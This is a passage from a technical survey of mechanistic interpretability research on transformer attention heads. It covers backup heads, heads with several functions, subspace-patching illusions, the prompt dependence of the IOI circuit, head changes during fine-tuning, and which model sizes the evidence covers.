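Researchers should also remove suspected substitutes together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects, as in the table of name movers and backups. They should do the same for other groups of heads of equal size and similar depth. If they don't know which heads might be substitutes, they can use a conditional scan to find possible ones. For the 141 candidates in GPT-2 small, the scan takes 283 runs over the prompts, plus one with the model intact, while testing every pair would take about 10,000.

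A scan only identifies candidate heads, and freezing them can test whether they compensate for the removed heads. The researcher removes the original heads, holds the candidates at the outputs they had in the intact model so that they cannot respond, and measures the further loss. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze different sets of eight heads. Freezing the known backups produced a further loss of 0.57 logits, freezing the heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest produced a loss of 0.90, and freezing random heads produced a loss of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37.

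A large loss from freezing heads does not prove that they are backups for the removed heads. Freezing eight heads chosen by an attribution score caused a loss of 1.36 logits, although none of them was a known backup. Freezing a suppression head can also cause a loss, because the head still subtracts its original amount from the answer's logit, which the removal has already lowered. The sign of each head's direct effect before and after the removal helps distinguish these cases. Freezing can also put the model in an off-distribution state, so it needs the same random controls as an ablation.

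## What a head's effect says about its function, and how far it holds

If ablating a head has a large effect, the head itself causes that effect, and other components don't hide or inflate it, then the researcher knows that the model uses the head on the tested prompts. The result doesn't show what else the head does, or whether a description based on those prompts would hold on other text or in another model.

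### Heads with several functions

Head 1.4 in a small four-layer attention-only model, trained on web text and code, is an early example of a head with several behaviours. It acted as an induction head in some contexts and attended to the last few tokens in others. In code, it often attended from one line's indentation to a deeper indentation further up. Researchers built a set of prompts for each behaviour and, at the position where the behaviour occurred, forced the head to attend only to the start-of-text token. The share of correct top predictions fell from 93% to 25% on the induction prompts and from 100% to 4% on the indentation prompts. On the recent-token prompts, it fell from 100% to 80%, and the probability of the correct token fell from 0.87 to 0.40. Testing only one set of prompts would have led researchers to name the head after that behaviour alone.

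Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated how common such heads are in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, using the heads' results side by side before the output projection. The autoencoder's learned directions, or features, are often easier to interpret than a head. Each feature direction $d_i$ consists of 12 slices, one for each head, so the share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

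$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}$$

If a feature's slices have lengths 3 and 1 for two heads and 0 for the rest, the first head's share of that feature is 0.75. For each head, one of the researchers looked at the ten features of which it had the largest shares and judged whether they were related. They were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads have at least two functions.

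The paper's abstract gives the share as "at least 90%", but this is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the person inspecting a head's ten features might have missed what they had in common, in which case the true share would be lower. It could also be higher, because a head whose ten features are related may still have more than one function.

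The autoencoder's features suggested that head 10.2 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps to complete web addresses. In a check that did not use the autoencoder, ablating head 10.2 raised the loss on artificial prompts for each task more than ablating any other head in layer 10. This confirms that the head contributes to two unrelated tasks, but nobody has run such a check on the other 129 heads.

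The same method showed that two induction heads, 5.1 and 5.5, behave differently. Most of the top features for 5.1 responded only when at least two consecutive tokens had occurred before. On repeated random tokens, 5.1's attention to the expected next token rose from below 0.3 after one matching token to over 0.7 after longer matches, while 5.5's was already about 0.7 after one. Kissane and colleagues then took natural text with longer matches and changed one token so that only a single token still matched. The score of 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the score of 5.5 was still 0.43. Ablating 5.1 on prompts that repeat single words could therefore make it look useless.

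Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, also has at least one head with several functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined the model with a tool that displays a head's behaviour across a wide range of text. Earlier work had found that one early head helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. The same head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The queries, keys and outputs for the three behaviours formed separate clusters. Luger and colleagues did not ablate the head, so these results don't show how much the model depends on each behaviour.

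Studying a head on broader text can also make its function look more unified. A second head in Haiku 3.5 seemed specialised for multiple-choice questions, because it attended to the correct option and copied its label. On ordinary text, it did something similar when classifying sentiment and tracking speakers in a dialogue. It seemed to find and copy whatever content the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single function, but they studied only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test.

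Because a head can have several functions, the prompts used in a single-head ablation determine which one the experiment measures. IOI prompts can show that a head matters for names but not that it also matters for web addresses. Ordinary text covers all the head's functions, but if removing the head raises the loss by 0.5 nats on 1% of tokens and has no effect elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.005 nats. An ablation may also have off-target effects on a second task because the head contributes to that task, rather than because the ablation disturbs the model in general.

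### Functions spread over several heads

The three name movers in the IOI circuit share a function, and a researcher can recognise it in any one of them because each copies the name it attends to. A shared function would be harder to recognise in attention superposition, where it would be visible only in the combined output of several heads, each of which might seem to be doing something else.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. What a head should copy from one word sometimes depends on another word it isn't attending to. The paper argues that this favors spreading the computation across heads that attend to different words, so that their outputs reinforce or cancel one another. Luger and colleagues also suspect that some functions are spread across heads in this way, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language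 model.

If such functions exist, ablating one head at a time could miss them, since the remaining heads would still supply most of the output. Ablating the whole group would remove the function along with everything else those heads do, so a researcher could not attribute the measured damage to one function.

Recent methods therefore try to replace heads with smaller units. Luger and colleagues compare three methods that describe an attention layer's output as a sum of a few learned directions. Sparse autoencoders operate after the model has computed its attention patterns. Multi-token transcoders combine the model's own patterns in new proportions for each unit, and Low-Rank Sparse Attention learns new patterns for groups of units. In principle, all three can separate the functions of one head and bring together the parts of a function that several heads share.

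These methods can also split something that is better understood as a whole. An induction head can copy almost any word, so its output can point in very many directions. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of separate features of the form "this particular word comes next by induction". Luger and colleagues propose testing a decomposition more strictly by replacing a head that has several functions with new heads that have only one each, and checking that together they reproduce the original output. They present this as an open problem.

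### Patching part of an activation

A researcher who has found a direction that seems to carry one piece of information can patch only that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be a component's activations on prompts A and B. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$a_B^{\text{patched}}=a_B+(v\cdot a_A-v\cdot a_B)\,v$$

The activation now has the same component along $v$ as on prompt A and the same component orthogonal to $v$ as on prompt B.

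Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. This takes only two dimensions. Suppose the activation is (2, 0) on prompt A and (−2, 0) on prompt B, and later layers read only the second number. The first number distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0 on these prompts, so it is dormant. Now patch from A into B in different ways:

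| What is patched | Resulting activation | Number that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The first number | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The second number | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| The direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | (0, 2) | 2 |

For the diagonal direction, $v\cdot a_A=\sqrt2$ and $v\cdot a_B=-\sqrt2$, so the patch adds $2\sqrt2\,v=(2,2)$ to (−2, 0), giving (0, 2). The difference in the first number has changed the second number to 2, a value it never has on either prompt. If that value makes the model switch its answer, the patch appears to succeed, even though the value that later layers read is the same on both prompts without the patch.

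MLPs are a natural place for this to happen in a transformer. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and an output matrix maps their activations to the 768 numbers of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations are lost. Those dimensions can still vary with the prompt.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the IOI task, using distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the signal that directs the name movers away from one of the two positions. They trained one direction among the neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found important, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names, using sentences that DAS had not been trained on.

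| What is patched | Average fall in the logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, without the part the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

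A fall of more than 100% means that the model now tends to favour the wrong name. Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the logit difference, but most of that effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and patching all the neurons slightly helped the right answer. The residual stream direction passed both tests and was similar to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78.

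As a control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. They still found a direction among its neurons that changed the answer, with an even larger effect. Training cannot have stored a position signal in random weights, so a successful optimised patch is not enough to show that the model has learned to use that component.

Patching a whole head avoids the version of the problem that arises in MLPs. A head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers and writes them into 768 dimensions, so the output projection normally doesn't discard any of them. But a head supplies only part of its layer's output, and two heads can cancel each other. If swapping the names raises one head's contribution by 2 logits and lowers its neighbour's by 2, patching either head alone changes the answer, but patching both does nothing. Both heads respond to the names, but that doesn't show that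 the layer as a whole passes the information on.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's natural activations generally vary in directions that the next step ignores, so good explanations can also involve those directions. In their view, a patch that uses them shows something about how the network represents information.

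The two-dimensional example shows why the description is disputable. Each activation is the sum of two parts, one along the diagonal (1, 1) and the other along the diagonal (1, −1). On prompt A, the first part adds 1 to the second number and the other subtracts 1, and on prompt B the signs are reversed. We could therefore describe the activation as containing either one dormant direction or two active signals that always cancel. Patching one diagonal breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues discuss the second description, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating heads would contain a pair of signals that cancel so exactly.

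Wu and colleagues also tried to show that the test for illusions rejects a direction that its inventors consider genuine. They used a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output equals $x$. The third hidden value carries the signal. When the input is 1, patching in that value from an input of 5 correctly gives an output of 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of this direction, leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2), the same intervention gave only 1.8, so the genuine direction looks like an illusion by the test.

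This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a vector of length 1. With the vector rescaled to that length, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it makes it smaller. The example doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either, because the direction they call illusory in this network leaves a vector that points the same way, so it passes too. The network has only one output and therefore only one connected direction, so the test cannot be used to distinguish the two cases.

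The evidence from real models matters more. Wu and colleagues object that patching the MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. In their own work on a reasoning task, the success rate of such patches was often around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the share of changed answers is too strict a measure for one component, because several components carry the position signal together. Three components that each removed half of the logit difference would together change the answer, though none could alone.

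The IOI result is open to either interpretation, but the paper's results on facts are harder to dismiss. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions in single MLP layers to make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along these directions changed the model's answers, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part or patched all the neurons instead.

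Later experiments suggest that the danger comes mainly from the optimisation. In the study that planted hidden pathways in four models, Liu and Chen also ran DAS on the unmodified models, but barred it from using the direction it normally finds or the main directions in which the activations vary. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on verb agreement at the last token depended on later neurons activating outside their normal range. In one test on Pythia-6.9B, none of 2,232 successes did. An optimiser can therefore find unusual pathways in at least one unmodified model when it cannot use the usual one, though Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates.

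Researchers can make this less likely by penalising unnatural activity while they train the direction. In GPT-2 small with planted pathways, such a penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that relied on the pathways from nearly all to under 5%, but it did not stop restricted DAS from using them. Grant and colleagues used a different penalty in a model with 7 billion parameters and brought the altered states closer to natural ones without losing accuracy. An easy first check is to compare patching the direction with patching the whole component. If patching the direction works and patching the whole component does not, the researcher should explain why before claiming that the component carries the signal.

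### Finding a fact and editing it

Similarly, tracing a fact to a layer is a poor guide to where an edit to that fact will succeed. Rank-one model editing (ROME), introduced by Meng and colleagues in 2022, changes the output matrix of one MLP so that, for example, the model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with a different city. They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose where to edit. But according to Makelov and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits can work whether or not the fact appears to be stored in the edited layer.

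The mathematics of subspace patching suggests a reason. If $x$ is the activity of the MLP's neurons and $W$ is its output matrix, the two interventions add these vectors to the MLP's output:

$$\text{edit: }(b\cdot x)\,a\qquad\qquad\text{patch: }(v\cdot x'-v\cdot x)\,Wv$$

Here $a$ and $b$ define the edit, and $x'$ is the activity on the other prompt. Both interventions add a fixed vector scaled by a number that depends on $x$. Makelov and colleagues showed that for every misleading patch, there is an edit with exactly the same effect at the patched token. An edit can therefore produce the new city through a route that the model did not use to recall the old one.

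These results concern MLP layers, not attention heads, so they don't show that the heads picked out by patching are poor places to intervene. They do show that being able to produce an answer by changing a component isn't evidence that the model normally gets the answer from there.

### Other prompts

The IOI circuit best shows how much a finding depends on the prompts, because many researchers have re-examined it. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the model represents the position that the S-inhibition heads pass on. Kissane and colleagues used their features to form a more specific hypothesis that the signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and" in "Mary and John".

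To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from very different prompts. These prompts used other names and had extra text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but the name was still on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of zeroing those outputs. In a second experiment, the other prompts differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", and the model kept just 43%.

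The word "and" evidently matters, although less than 43% should have remained if the signal depended on it entirely. This matters for transfer because a researcher could vary the names, places and objects in thousands of prompts without changing the connecting word, and the heads would look as if they tracked position in general.

Even the choice of object can affect how well a model does the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts, each with one of eight objects. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which someone gave "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). In repeats with other random prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75.0% to 93.3%.

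This does not mean that the IOI circuit breaks down on keys, because Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as wrong unless the first word the model produced was the right name. After "gave the keys to", the model may have preferred a word such as "the" to either name, and the logit difference between the names could still have been normal. They also did not intervene on any heads. They did remove the feature most strongly associated with failure, which was labeled "cryptographic keys", but accuracy stayed about as low (6.7% before, 4.4% after). To find out whether the heads behave differently, someone would have to patch them on these prompts and measure the two names' logits.

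The verb agreement circuits that Wu, Tonin and Cevher found hardly overlapped between two groups of sentences, which suggests that templates matter for other tasks too. It is therefore safest to list the templates tested alongside a description such as "head 9.9 copies the name that isn't repeated". Whether a head's function carries over to another task needs separate tests. Head 10.2 has different functions in two tasks, so finding the same head in two circuits isn't enough to show that the model solves both tasks in the same way.

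### Further training

Most models in use are trained further after learning to predict text, and a head may not keep its importance during that training. Park and colleagues compared models before and after several kinds of reasoning training. They mainly found that the training adds new heads to the circuits for mathematics problems. They call a head emergent if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the original's.

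The number and stability of these heads depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions, added many heads to the circuit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. About half of them appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained at the end of training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, added fewer heads. Heads entered and left the circuit during GRPO training, and their number rose and fell with the reward. After distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's solutions, about two thirds of the original circuit's heads remained active.

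The location of the new heads differed between model families, with fine-tuning adding them mostly in the middle and late layers of the Qwen model but in the early and middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Park and colleagues suggest that this is because the Qwen model was already better at mathematics, but they did not test that explanation.

The ablations support a weaker conclusion than Park and colleagues' claim that zeroing the emergent heads of the distilled models consistently lowers performance. All four scores fell in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but three of the four rose in the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 40.0 to 53.3, or four more problems out of 30, and its 2025 score rose from 43.3 to 46.6. Its score on a test of graduate-level science questions barely changed, from 35.3 to 35.8, and only its AMC score fell, from 81.9 to 78.3.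 The gains may be chance, since each contest has so few problems, but they are not evidence that the larger model needs these heads.

The same heads can also appear to support reasoning on one test and hinder it on another. Park and colleagues took heads that had emerged during GRPO and halved their outputs in the original model. The AIME score fell from 13.3 to 3.3, while the score on MATH, another set of mathematics problems, rose from 56 to 63.

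The comparison that defines emergent heads also used different prompts for the two models. For the original model, the clean prompt contained its own style of answer and the corrupted prompt contained the reasoning model's style. For the reasoning model, Park and colleagues reversed the two. The circuits could therefore differ because the prompts did, even if the heads had not changed. They could also differ because automatic searches are unstable, as other studies found when they redrew the prompts. Running both models repeatedly on the same pairs of prompts would show which heads had really changed.

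Some heads seem to keep their function after further training, as the retrieval heads did in models adapted for chat or longer texts. Selecting heads by a simple score on a fixed test may give more stable results than searching for a whole circuit, but nobody has compared the two approaches on the same trained models.

### Which models the evidence covers

As of late 2026, the amount of detail still falls sharply as models get larger.

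| Kind of evidence | Main models |
|---|---|
| A circuit with separate tests of its heads' roles | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters); simpler circuits in Gemma 2-2B, Qwen 3-4B and Llama 3.1-8B |
| An inspection of every head for several functions | GPT-2 small |
| Heads compared across sizes within one family | Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters |
| Groups of heads chosen by a score, then ablated or patched | Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and InternLM models, mostly from 1 to 20 billion parameters, and Llama 2 70B |
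| Attention patterns and estimated contributions, without ablation | Claude Haiku 3.5 |

The function-vector experiments on Llama 2 70B show that a method can work at that size, but they tested 100 heads as a group and did not establish what each one does. Circuit analysis of larger models dates back to at least 2023, when Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. But these models have not had the repeated testing that exposed the role of "and" in GPT-2 small.

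Larger models can give different results, and experiments on them take more compute. In the Pythia family, for instance, measurements of how other heads compensate for an ablated one in models below 2.8 billion parameters would have wrongly predicted what happens in larger models. Role labels do not always transfer even between small models. Head numbers don't correspond across models, so a head in another model needs its own tests before it gets the same label as a head in GPT-2 small.
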